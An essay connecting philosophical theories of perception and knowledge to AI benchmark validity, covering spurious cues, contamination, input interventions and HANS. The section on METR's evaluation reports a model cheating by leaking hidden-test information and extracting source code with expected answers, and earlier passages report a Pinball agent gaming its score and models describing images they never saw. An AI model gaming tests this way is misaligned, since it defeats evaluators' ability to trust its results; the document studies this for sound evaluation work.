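Chisholm also had to exclude mental images that a thing prompts but the person assembles from memory, so he required that the person's sensing vary as the thing varies. Since an experimenter could fake this variation by controlling the person's imagery, he added that the sensing must depend on the energy the thing itself delivers to the senses. An evaluator who changes a question to see whether the answer changes is looking for the same sort of variation, and has the same reason to ask what produced it.

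Bogdan thinks that no account of this type can succeed, however many conditions we add. A table is also a collection of molecules, and it has parts and surfaces. Light from the table carries information about all of these, and a causal chain connects all of them to the viewer's neurons, so the chain alone doesn't explain why we say that the viewer sees a table and not some molecules. Bogdan argues that we have to consider what the viewer represents to explain this. For example, light from a motionless fly may reach a frog's eyes, but the frog does not represent the fly. Bogdan ends with a hybrid account, in which the representation determines what type of thing a state is about and the causal link determines which particular thing.

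An evaluator who traces the causes of an answer has a similar problem. Suppose the system picks C on question 14. The causes of that choice include the letters in option C, its length, the writers' decision to add a qualification, and the biological fact that made the qualification necessary. To conclude that the system responds to length and not to biology, the evaluator needs to know which differences affect its choice.

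Dretske later offered a way to select which item in a causal chain we perceive. As Alston summarises it, one state of affairs carries the information that another obtains if, roughly, the first could not have been the case without the second. On this account, we perceive the first item back along the chain about which our experience carries information. We can apply just the idea of carrying information to the quiz. Apart from ties, the system could not have picked C unless C was the longest option, so its pick carries the information that C is longest, but not that C is correct, because the longest option is wrong on 40 of the 200 questions.

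### Goldman's causal theory of knowledge

The same sort of luck is a problem for theories of knowledge. Philosophers had often taken knowledge to be justified true belief, and in 1963 Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples. In one of them, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, but no idea where his friend Brown is. He picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones does not own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but he doesn't seem to know it.

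In 1967 Alvin Goldman proposed that a person knows a fact only if the fact is causally connected in an appropriate way with the person's belief. Smith's belief does not meet this condition, because Brown's presence in Barcelona makes the belief true but has nothing to do with why Smith holds it. The fact need not cause the belief. If a friend tells me on Sunday that she intends to go into town on Monday, I can know that she will go, because her intention causes both my belief and her trip.

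Goldman also required people who infer a fact from its effects to reconstruct correctly the important links in the causal chain from the fact to their belief. Suppose a man finds solidified lava around a mountain and concludes that the mountain erupted long ago. He knows this if the eruption left the lava there. But suppose someone removed all of that lava, and a century later someone else, who knew nothing of the eruption, spread new lava around as a hoax. The man's conclusion is still true, but he doesn't know it, because the eruption no longer explains what he found.

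The biology quiz differs from the Barcelona case because the quiz writers' extra care over the correct options causally connects the facts to the system's answers. On Goldman's theory, whether the system knows the answers depends on whether this connection is appropriate. It presumably isn't, because the system reconstructs no part of the causal chain.

A shrewd student might notice the writers' habit and reason that C is probably right because it is the longest option. This student does reconstruct the chain, and if the habit were regular enough, Goldman's theory would seem to allow that the student knows C is right, even though the student may know no biology. The theory is about knowledge of individual facts, and someone can know a fact through an ability other than the one the test is meant to measure.

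The theory also covers only part of what benchmarks test, because Goldman restricted it to empirical knowledge. The fact that 23 plus 34 is 57 doesn't cause anything, so if a system is asked for that sum, an evaluator can trace causes from the question to the answer but not from the fact to the answer.

### Barns and facades

Goldman changed his account in 1976, partly because of a case in which the causal connection is good. Henry is driving through the countryside, sees a barn in plain view, and correctly believes that it is a barn. He doesn't know that the district is full of papier-mâché facades that look exactly like barns from the road. He has just arrived and happens to be looking at a real barn.

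The barn causes Henry's belief in the ordinary way, through light and working eyes. Even so, Goldman thought we would be reluctant to say that Henry knows it is a barn, because he would have believed the same thing about a facade. On Goldman's new account, Henry knows it is a barn only if he can tell his actual situation from the relevant alternatives, which are the ones we have to take seriously in the circumstances.

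An alternative counts against Henry only if he would get it wrong and it looks much the same to him as the actual situation. Someone who tends to mistake wolves for dogs can still know by sight that a dachshund is a dog, since a wolf looks nothing like a dachshund. Similarly, a system's errors on some questions need not undermine its correct answers to others unless the questions are alike in the features the system responds to.

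Deciding which alternatives are relevant is harder. If there were no facades for hundreds of miles, we would normally say that Henry knows he sees a barn, even though somebody could have built a facade there. Goldman didn't give a precise rule for such cases, and an evaluator may find it difficult to list the relevant alternatives for a system that people will use for many purposes.

The quiz's facades are the 40 questions whose longest option is wrong. A system that registers only length cannot distinguish these from the other 160, so it answers all 160 correctly and all 40 incorrectly. A system that ignored length but knew enough biology to answer 80% of the questions would be expected to get about 128 of the 160 and 32 of the 40 right. Both systems score 80%, but an evaluator who thinks of length can tell them apart by sorting the existing answers according to whether the longest option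 was correct.

If the longest option had been right in all 200 questions, the evaluator could not have made this comparison. The system would have scored 100%, and the evaluator would have had to write some questions in which a shorter option was correct. So the discrimination account requires questions on which the rival explanations predict different answers, but these do not always have to be new.

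### Sosa's archer

The philosopher Ernest Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, and adroit if it shows the archer's skill. Sosa calls it apt if it is accurate because it is adroit. Suppose a skilled archer releases an arrow that would normally hit the target. A gust of wind blows it off course, but a second gust happens to blow it back, and it hits. The shot is accurate and adroit, but it isn't apt, because the second gust put the arrow on target.

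Sosa calls a belief apt if it is correct because the believer was competent. He defines competence as a disposition to succeed when one tries, provided one is in suitable condition and circumstances. A good driver who is asleep or on an icy road still has the underlying skill but cannot drive well. Sosa's definition of competence is close to the one used for AI evaluation.

Sosa's account gives a different result about the barn. Henry's ability to recognise barns by sight explains why he is right, so his belief is apt even though he could easily have been wrong. Likewise, an archer's hit can be apt even if a gust could easily have spoiled it. Sosa accepts that Henry has what he calls animal knowledge, which requires only an apt belief. He denies that Henry has reflective knowledge, which also requires, roughly, an apt grasp that the belief is apt.

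Whether the quiz answers are apt depends on which competence we ask about. The longest-option system is competent at finding the longest option, and this competence explains all 160 of its correct answers. The answers are apt as displays of that competence, but none of them is apt as a display of competence in biology.

A success can also fail to display competence even when it isn't lucky in any ordinary sense. Jennifer Lackey objected to accounts like Sosa's with the case of a visitor to Chicago who asks a passer-by for directions. The visitor comes to know the way, but the passer-by's knowledge mostly explains why the visitor gets it right. Defenders of these accounts can reply that the visitor uses some competence in deciding whom to ask and whether to trust the answer. A system that looks up every answer in a reliable reference work would be similar. Its correct answers would not be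 accidental, but they would be poor evidence of what it could do without the reference work.

### When the right ability works in the wrong way

Aptness requires that competence cause the success, but causation alone is not quite enough. Donald Davidson described this problem, which philosophers call deviant causation, for intentional action in 1973. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and believes he could do this by loosening his hold. The thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His desire and belief cause what he wanted, but he doesn't drop the man intentionally.

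The archer can have the same problem. Suppose a spectator who admires good technique has a powerful fan. When a gust blows a skilful shot off course, the spectator uses the fan to push the arrow back, but does nothing for clumsy shots. The arrow therefore hits the target because the archer shot it skilfully. Most of us would still deny that the hit displays the archer's skill in the way a normal hit does.

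Sosa answers that the success must manifest the competence, not merely be caused in part by it. He doesn't try to define manifestation. Like Grice on seeing, he relies on our ability to recognise clear examples, and he thinks a theory can be useful without analysing the notion further. Alston complains that Grice tells us only that the objects we see are causally involved in the way that objects we see are involved. A similar complaint applies to Sosa. "Manifestation" is a name for the difference between a normal hit and one assisted by the spectator's fan, but it gives little help in judging an unfamiliar case.

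Language models supply many unfamiliar cases. Suppose a system uses its knowledge of biology to recognise that question 14 is about cell division. It has also learned that the answer to questions about cell division in this quiz is usually C, so it outputs C without considering the options. If it had known no biology, it would not have recognised the topic and might well have chosen something else. Its knowledge of biology is therefore a cause of its correct answer, but it did not use that knowledge to work out which option was right.

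An evaluator who found that the answer depended on biological knowledge, and checked nothing else, would wrongly count this as a success in biology. Reordering the options would help, because the system would still choose C after the right answer had moved to A. We can recognise this route as deviant because we have a full description of it. With a real system, the evaluator would first have to find the route, and might then disagree with others about whether it was a legitimate way to answer.

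### Where the checks disagree

Goldman's causal theory suggests that an evaluator should trace what led to an answer. His discrimination account suggests varying the alternatives to see whether the system can tell them apart. Sosa's account suggests checking whether the success came from the ability the test is meant to measure. All three checks count against the longest-option system, but they give different results for other systems that might take the quiz.

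| How the system answers | Trace the cause | Vary the alternatives | Ask whether competence in biology produced the success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the longest option | The route runs through length | Fails when a shorter option is right | No |
| Recalls a memorised answer key | The route runs through earlier exposure to the quiz | Passes if the changes leave the right answer alone; fails if they make another option right | No |
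| Uses biology to recognise the topic, then picks the usual letter | The route includes knowledge of biology | Fails when the options change places | Only in a deviant way |
| Reasons correctly from biology, but a common trick in similar questions would mislead it | The route runs through sound biological reasoning | Fails on the questions with the trick | Yes |

The table assumes that the memoriser stores the text of the right option and can therefore still find it after someone moves or pads the options.

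Like Henry, the system in the last row reached its answer by a good route and used the relevant ability, but it would have failed on a similar question. The right verdict depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone who asks whether the system worked out this answer can reasonably say that it did. But a hospital that will send the system many questions containing the trick has good reason to care more about the failures.

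Asking whether an ability produced a success is also less of a procedure than the other two checks, because an evaluator cannot observe aptness directly and has to infer it from how the answers vary, what is known about their causes, or both. The philosophical accounts do not settle by themselves whether this inference ever requires evidence from inside the system.

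## Spurious cues in benchmarks

The biology quiz is invented, but researchers have found similar faults in many real benchmarks. They often call a system that exploits such a fault a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that careful examination showed Hans relied on his questioners' subtle facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see a face.

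### How a cue gets into a test

People who write hundreds of test questions fall into habits, and programs that generate questions from templates also produce regularities. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, examined two template-based tests of visual and spatial understanding. In VSI-Bench, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench, some questions ask which of two objects is closer. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, while a bookcase is never the closer object in the 42 questions that include one.

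Cues can also come from how researchers build a benchmark. Some benchmarks mix answerable questions about a picture with unanswerable ones, to test whether a system can tell them apart. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) reports that in one part of such a benchmark, MM-UPD, a classifier could separate the two kinds perfectly from the text of the questions alone. The designers had made the unanswerable questions by removing options or filling in templates, which left traces in the text.

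Contamination works differently, because a system that recognises a leaked question does not need a pattern that runs through the whole test.

The scoring rule can also be at fault, if a system can score well without doing the task. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, describe a neural network that learned to play the Atari game Pinball. It moved the ball close to a high-scoring switch, then nudged the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch indefinitely. It achieved an excellent score without ever using the flippers, but a real pinball machine would probably have ended the game after a few strong nudges.

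A system learns to use a cue because the cue reduces its errors in training. Training adjusts the system towards the right answers in its examples, however it reaches them. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) measures a cue's usefulness by its coverage and productivity. Suppose a test has n questions with m options each, and the cue picks out one option in α of the questions. Its coverage is α/n, and its productivity is the share of those α questions in which that option is right. Following the cue helps if its productivity is greater than 1/m, the success rate of random guessing. In the biology quiz, ignoring ties, length has a coverage of 100% and a productivity of 80%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

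A system can learn such a cue without seeing the test. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions made from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score on the benchmark rose by 20.4 points with the videos (from 36.7 to 57.1) and by 18.8 points without them (from 25.9 to 44.7).

### The horse and the source tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues also compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs labelled with 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of an image statistically. The two performed almost equally well on horses, with an average precision of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks the pictures with a horse above the rest.

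To see what the classifiers responded to, the researchers used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It divides the classifier's output among the inputs to the last step of the computation, then repeats this for each earlier step until it reaches the pixels. The pixels' shares add up to the output, and a heatmap shows where they are largest. The heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider for the network, but a source tag in the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier.

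About 20% of the horse pictures carried a copyright watermark. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a program had collected the photographs from Flickr, where horse pictures in particular often had one. The contest's organisers and entrants had overlooked the watermarks for years.

The researchers then removed the tag from a picture of a horse. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from car to horse. These edits show that the tag affects the Fisher vector classifier's answer, which the heatmap alone does not establish. But the researchers used the heatmap to decide what to edit, and nobody had thought of the tag in the years before.

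The tag can't explain the whole score, since about four-fifths of the horse pictures had no tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heatmaps by similarity, they found four strategies. Two used the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. Another used hurdles and other signs of a riding event, and the last used the horse and rider. The neural network used a different cue, recognising some aeroplanes by the plain blue borders that appeared when software padded the pictures to make them square. The researchers had missed this cue when they inspected the network's heatmaps by eye.

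### Answering from half the input

In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. For two large data sets for this task, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers read premises and wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each premise. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a classifier could do the task without seeing the premise, which should be impossible.

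"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" reports results for a simple text classifier that looks only at which words and pairs of words occur. Given only the hypothesis, the classifier labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35%.

The cues came from the workers' shortcuts. To write a sentence that followed from the premise, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For a contradiction, they often used "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping. For the neutral category, they added a purpose or a cause, which made the sentences longer. In SNLI, about half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. The sample premise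 was about two dogs running through a field, and the sample hypotheses included "There are animals outdoors" and one about puppies running "to catch a stick".

Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test questions into "easy" ones, which the simple classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three leading systems scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that these systems relied heavily on the cues. The gap supports this, but a system that used only the simple classifier's cues would have got every hard question wrong. The systems must also have used something else, which could have been real inference or subtler cues.

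Having language models write the questions doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers that weren't given the premise also did well on model-written items. A classifier trained on one model's items did much better on other models' items than on SNLI, so items from different models may contain similar cues.

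Deleting easy questions can create new cues. For example, if designers remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word will indicate that a hypothesis is not a contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues thought it might be better to balance cues across the labels, and Niven and Kao did this for a test of argument comprehension.

Each question in that test gives a claim, a reason for it, and two warrants, which are statements that might connect the reason to the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that all the others do, which would support the opposite claim.

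BERT, a language model from 2018, scored 77% in the best of 20 training runs, just three points below people without training in the task. Niven and Kao found this suspicious because the questions require knowledge of the world that nobody had supplied. In 64% of the questions, one warrant contained "not" and the other didn't, and the one with "not" was right in 61% of those. They found many other cue words too. When they trained BERT on the warrants alone, which left no argument to understand, its best score was still 71%. Adding the reasons raised this by about four points, and adding the claims instead raised it by two. Niven and Kao add both gains to the 71% to account for the whole 77%, though this sum is rough because it combines the best results of separate sets of runs.

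Niven and Kao's balanced test is more convincing. They added a copy of each question with the claim negated, so that the other warrant became the right one. A system that looks only at the warrants chooses the same one both times, so it is right once in each pair. BERT's best score on the balanced test was 53%, and its average was 50%. They write that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". Training on balanced examples raised its score above chance, but they attribute this to further cues that depend on the claim and warrant together.

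### Visual tests without the images

Researchers can check visual benchmarks in the same way by removing the pictures. In *MMGist* (2026), five recent models answered an average of 66.7% of the questions in AI2D, a benchmark about diagrams, from the text alone. On MMMU, which covers university subjects, they answered 51.2%.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks and tested four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models kept an average of 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with images. They also often described the missing images in detail, as if they had seen them.

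That percentage overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks consists of 430 yes-or-no questions. A system that scored 70% with the images and guessed at random without them would get about 50%, and so keep 71% of its accuracy without using any cue. The table instead compares GPT-5.1's scores without images to the scores expected from guessing, which is more informative.

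| Benchmark | Guessing | Without images | With images | With images, after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 25% | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |

GPT-5.1 scored far above chance on all three benchmarks without seeing the images. For the last column, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. But if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), so the procedure would remove almost half of a benchmark that had no cues. It also tends to keep questions whose wording points to a wrong option, which may be why GPT-5.1 did worse than chance on the remaining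 MicroVQA questions. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures, and use them only to compare the three models.

In another experiment, which gives clearer evidence, they trained a small text-only model on questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On test questions it had not seen, the model outscored leading models that had the images and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A text-only model cannot read X-rays, so a high score on this benchmark is weak evidence that any other system can.

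A system can do well without the images either because it knows the subject or because it has learned regularities in the test. For example, Brown and colleagues note that someone who knows the usual size of refrigerators could answer a question about a refrigerator's height without a picture. To measure how much a model can gain from the test's regularities, they divided each benchmark into parts, trained a text-only model on the questions and answers in all but one part, and tested it on the part left out, repeating this for every part. Training raised the model's score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 on CV-Bench, but lowered it by 0.7 on MMMU. Yet GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images. MMMU's weakness therefore seems to be mostly that knowledge can replace the picture. A model that answers this way may know the subject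 well, and its score is misleading only as a measure of vision.

A benchmark can contain cues even if a model scores poorly on it without images. Before training, Brown and colleagues' model scored about equally poorly without images on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and on MMStar, whose designers had selected questions that require vision. Training then added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored lower when they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess, so a designer who screens questions with that prompt could miss some cues.

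Some recent benchmarks are much harder to answer without the images. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), removing the image lowered the accuracy of six open models by 34 to 61 points, even on the easiest version of the questions. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) repeated its whole test without images on GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model it evaluated. The model passed only 4 of 522 tasks on all three attempts, and 67 at least once. Many of those passes look like lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers. For instance, when asked whether a seated musician could reach the director, the model correctly answered no and explained that the director was too far away, although it had no picture.

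### Multiple choice without the question

Researchers can also check a multiple-choice test by showing the system only the answer options, without the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) did this with 12 models, using 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. All the models scored well above chance. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

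Balepur and colleagues argue that when a model picks the right answer from the options alone, this does not always reveal a fault in the test or the model. They read the reasoning that three models wrote before answering, which they treat only as soft evidence of what the models did. Some of it relied on superficial features, such as one number looking "messier" than the others. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, eliminated false statements, or tried to infer the missing question. On ARC, when a model tried to infer the question, its guess matched the meaning of the original 83% of the time if it then chose the right option, and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. Leaks of the questions into the training data could explain part of this, though no guess matched an original word for word.

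A model that sees only the four options of a science question can use some knowledge of science to infer the question and then answer it. It can also pick the right option with very little such knowledge. One question was about an exothermic reaction, and its options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

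*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) proposes removing the answer options. The system answers in its own words, and a language model checks whether the answer matches a reference. The rankings of several models changed significantly under this method. The method removes cues in the options, but it wouldn't stop a system from recalling a memorised answer.

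### Leaked answers and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

Cues usually make a score too high, but a test can also have faults that make it too low. SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark that OpenAI released in 2024, turned out to have both kinds of fault. It contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source software projects. In each task, the system receives a description of a bug and the unfixed code, then writes a change. It succeeds if the changed code passes hidden tests.

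OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious faults in their tests or description. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests required a function named get_annotation, which the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify.

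OpenAI chose these problems because its model often failed them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It is about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If all 82 were impossible to solve from the description, a system that solved everything else would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which would leave little room for improvement.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter, edit_only, that the description did not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it, which suggests that the model had seen the project's release notes in training.

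OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models from different developers and test what they had memorized. GPT-5 had the solutions and could try different approaches over 15 turns, and another model checked that it had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks, which shows that they had been trained on some of the material. OpenAI also says it found evidence that models do better on problems they were trained on, but it doesn't estimate how much contamination raised their overall scores.

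Together, the two faults make the score unreliable even for ranking systems. An overly strict test fails a competent programmer who has to work from the description but passes a system that remembers the original fix, so the score partly measures how much of the benchmark each system saw in training. OpenAI has stopped reporting the score, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed".

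### When cheating changes the score

A system can also satisfy the scoring rule by tampering with the test. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, encountered this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains the time horizon as the estimated time people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

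METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software setup. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR treats these attempts.

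| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Counting the cheating attempts as failures could underestimate the model, which might have completed some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would be most informative. METR also thinks the wording of the prompts and instructions can affect how much the model cheats.

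METR still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

A pass from the automatic scorer does not show whether a model cheated. To find out, an evaluator has to look at what the model did during the task. This is a check on how the model produced its result, even though it requires no access to the model's internal computation.

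### Having the ability as well as the cue

A system that uses a spurious cue may still have the ability the test is meant to measure. Asadi and colleagues say they are not claiming that models never use images. Balepur and colleagues found that models scored much higher on ARC with the question than without it, so the models were not relying only on the answer options.

Suppose a system knows the answers to 140 of the 200 questions in the biology quiz, with the same proportion known where the longest option is right as where it is wrong. When it doesn't know an answer, it picks the longest option. This gets 48 of the remaining 60 right, so it scores 188, or 94%. If an evaluator hides the questions and shows the system only the options, it picks the longest every time and scores 80%. Its score drops by only 14 percentage points, although it knows 70% of the answers. It could answer many of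 the questions either from knowledge or by length, so the drop greatly understates what it knows.

Sorting the original results by whether the longest option was right would still reveal this knowledge, since the system correctly answers 28 of the 40 questions where that option was wrong.

This works because the system uses length only when it doesn't know the answer. If it chose the longest option even when it knew the answer, it would also get all 40 wrong. Balancing the cue wouldn't reveal its knowledge either, because if the longest option were right in exactly a quarter of the questions, the system would score 25%, the same as random guessing. Niven and Kao's result has a similar limitation, because their balanced questions still contain the cue words. A score of 50% shows that BERT's answers did not reflect an understanding of the arguments, but a system that understood them and followed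 the cue words anyway could get the same score. To rule this out for the biology quiz, an evaluator could make all four options the same length and see whether the system starts to answer from what it knows.

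## Tests that change the question

Giving all four options the same length is an input intervention, in which an evaluator deliberately changes the question to see whether the answer changes as it would if the system were competent. It corresponds to moving the clock in Grice's example.

### Four versions of one question

Suppose option C in question 14 of the biology quiz is both the right answer and the longest. An evaluator can keep this length cue or remove it by making the options equally long. Separately, the evaluator can keep the relevant content or change it by rewording the question so that A becomes right. These choices give four versions of the question, and different systems would answer them differently.

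| Cue | Relevant content | Knows the biology | Picks the longest option | Recalls the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | C (right) | C (right) | C (right) |
| Kept | Altered | A (right) | C (wrong) | C (wrong) |
| Removed | Kept | C (right) | Guesses | C (right) |
| Removed | Altered | A (right) | Guesses | C (wrong) |

All three systems get the original version right. In the second version, the cue points to a wrong option. We can call a test made up of such questions cue-reversed. It shows that neither the memoriser nor the longest-option system is competent, but it doesn't distinguish them, since both answer C. The third version distinguishes them because the memoriser still answers correctly while the longest-option system has to guess.

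We can express the effect of the cue as a difference in accuracy:

effect = P(correct | do(cue)) − P(correct | do(no cue))

Here P(correct | …) is the probability that the system answers correctly under the condition after the bar. The "do", a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means the evaluator creates the condition by editing the questions. Sorting existing questions by whether they have the cue can give a different result from editing them. For example, if the quiz writers added most of their qualifications to right answers on easy topics, a system that ignored length would still do better on the questions whose right option was longest.

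A system that always picks the longest option scores 100% when that option is correct and 25% when the options are equally long, so the effect of the length cue is 75 percentage points. A system that knows 70% of the answers and uses length for the rest scores 100% and 77.5%, so the effect is 22.5 points. If a cue corrects ten answers and spoils ten others, accuracy stays the same, so it helps to also count how many answers change.

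### How much a passed test should count

Suppose an evaluator considers only two explanations of a system's answers, competence and cue-following, and gives each a probability of 0.5. A competent system would get a high score on the original quiz with probability 0.95, and a cue-follower with probability 0.90. Bayes' theorem tells the evaluator to multiply each explanation's starting probability by the probability it gave to the result, then rescale so that the total is 1. If the system scores highly, the probability of competence becomes

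(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51

The evaluator has learned almost nothing, because both explanations predicted the high score. Now suppose the system takes a cue-reversed test, which a competent system would pass with probability 0.90 and a cue-follower with probability 0.05. If it passes, the probability of competence rises to

(0.5 × 0.95 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.95

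If it fails, the probability falls to 0.10. These inputs are invented, but they show why one well-chosen test can provide more evidence than many ordinary questions.

The calculation assumes there are no other explanations. Suppose the evaluator starts again with 0.4 for competence, 0.4 for cue-following and 0.2 for some unlisted route, and that a system using the unlisted route would pass each test with probability 0.9. After the system passes both tests, the three products are 0.342, 0.018 and 0.162. The final probabilities are about 0.66 for competence, 0.03 for cue-following and 0.31 for the unlisted route.

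Further cue-reversed tests would barely help. They would rule out the remaining possibility of cue-following, but a system using the unlisted route would pass them as often as a competent one, so the probability of competence could never rise above about 0.68. To raise it further, the evaluator needs a test that a system using the unlisted route would probably fail, which is hard to design without knowing what the route is.

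In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) connects this problem to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Each is also "grue", a word Goodman invented for things that are green if first examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Both descriptions fit the evidence, but they imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date. Similarly, a record of correct answers may fit both "reasons about law" and "recognises patterns in questions from familiar sources". As Reynolds points out, more questions written by the same rule may not separate the two. Deliberately varying the questions can, if it changes a feature for which the two descriptions imply different results.

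Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the tests are independent given each explanation, meaning that once we know which route the system uses, its result on one test doesn't help us predict its result on the other. This may be false. If the unlisted routes that pass the first test are exactly the ones that pass the second, the chance of passing both is 0.9 rather than 0.81, and the probability of competence ends at about 0.63. The error is small here but grows with the number of tests. Ten cue-reversed quizzes by the same writers may all contain the same second cue, and passing all ten would then be little more evidence of competence than passing one. Reynolds gives a similar warning about studies that share data or test related models.

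### HANS

An early and influential test of this kind kept the cue and changed the right answer. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that natural language inference systems assume a hypothesis follows whenever all its words appear in the premise. A system that assumes this will correctly conclude that "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor", but will wrongly conclude that it also follows from "The actor was paid by the judge".

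The MultiNLI training data gave reason to expect this. Among its examples with complete overlap, 2,158 supported the rule and only 261 contradicted it. About half of those 261 had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a system could keep the rule and handle them with a second crude rule about negation.

McCoy and colleagues generated a collection of 30,000 sentence pairs from templates, called HANS. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise but follows from it in only half of the pairs. They also included two narrower versions of the rule, one for hypotheses that copy an unbroken string of words from the premise and one for hypotheses that copy a complete grammatical unit. In terms of the four versions above, every pair in HANS keeps the cue.

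The researchers trained four models, including BERT, on MultiNLI, and all of them did well on its test questions. On HANS, they were nearly always right when the hypothesis followed. When it didn't, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would have given 50%. A model that always answers "it follows" gets 50% on HANS as a whole, the same as random guessing, so the evidence for the rule comes from scoring the two halves separately.

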